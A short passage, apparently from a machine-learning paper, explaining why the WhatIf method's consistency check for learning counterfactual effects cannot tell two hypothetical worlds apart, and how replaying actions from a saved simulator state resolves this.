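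*WhatIf* tries to learn such individual effects from ordinary recordings with a consistency check. The model predicts the result of another action, infers the hidden properties of the scene from that prediction, and must then recover the actual result. This check cannot distinguish the two worlds, because a model that changes 8 cm to 2 cm and back passes in the second world, just as one that leaves 8 cm unchanged passes in the first. Running both pushes from a saved state would distinguish them, and *WhatIf* includes an optional loss for simulators that allow this.
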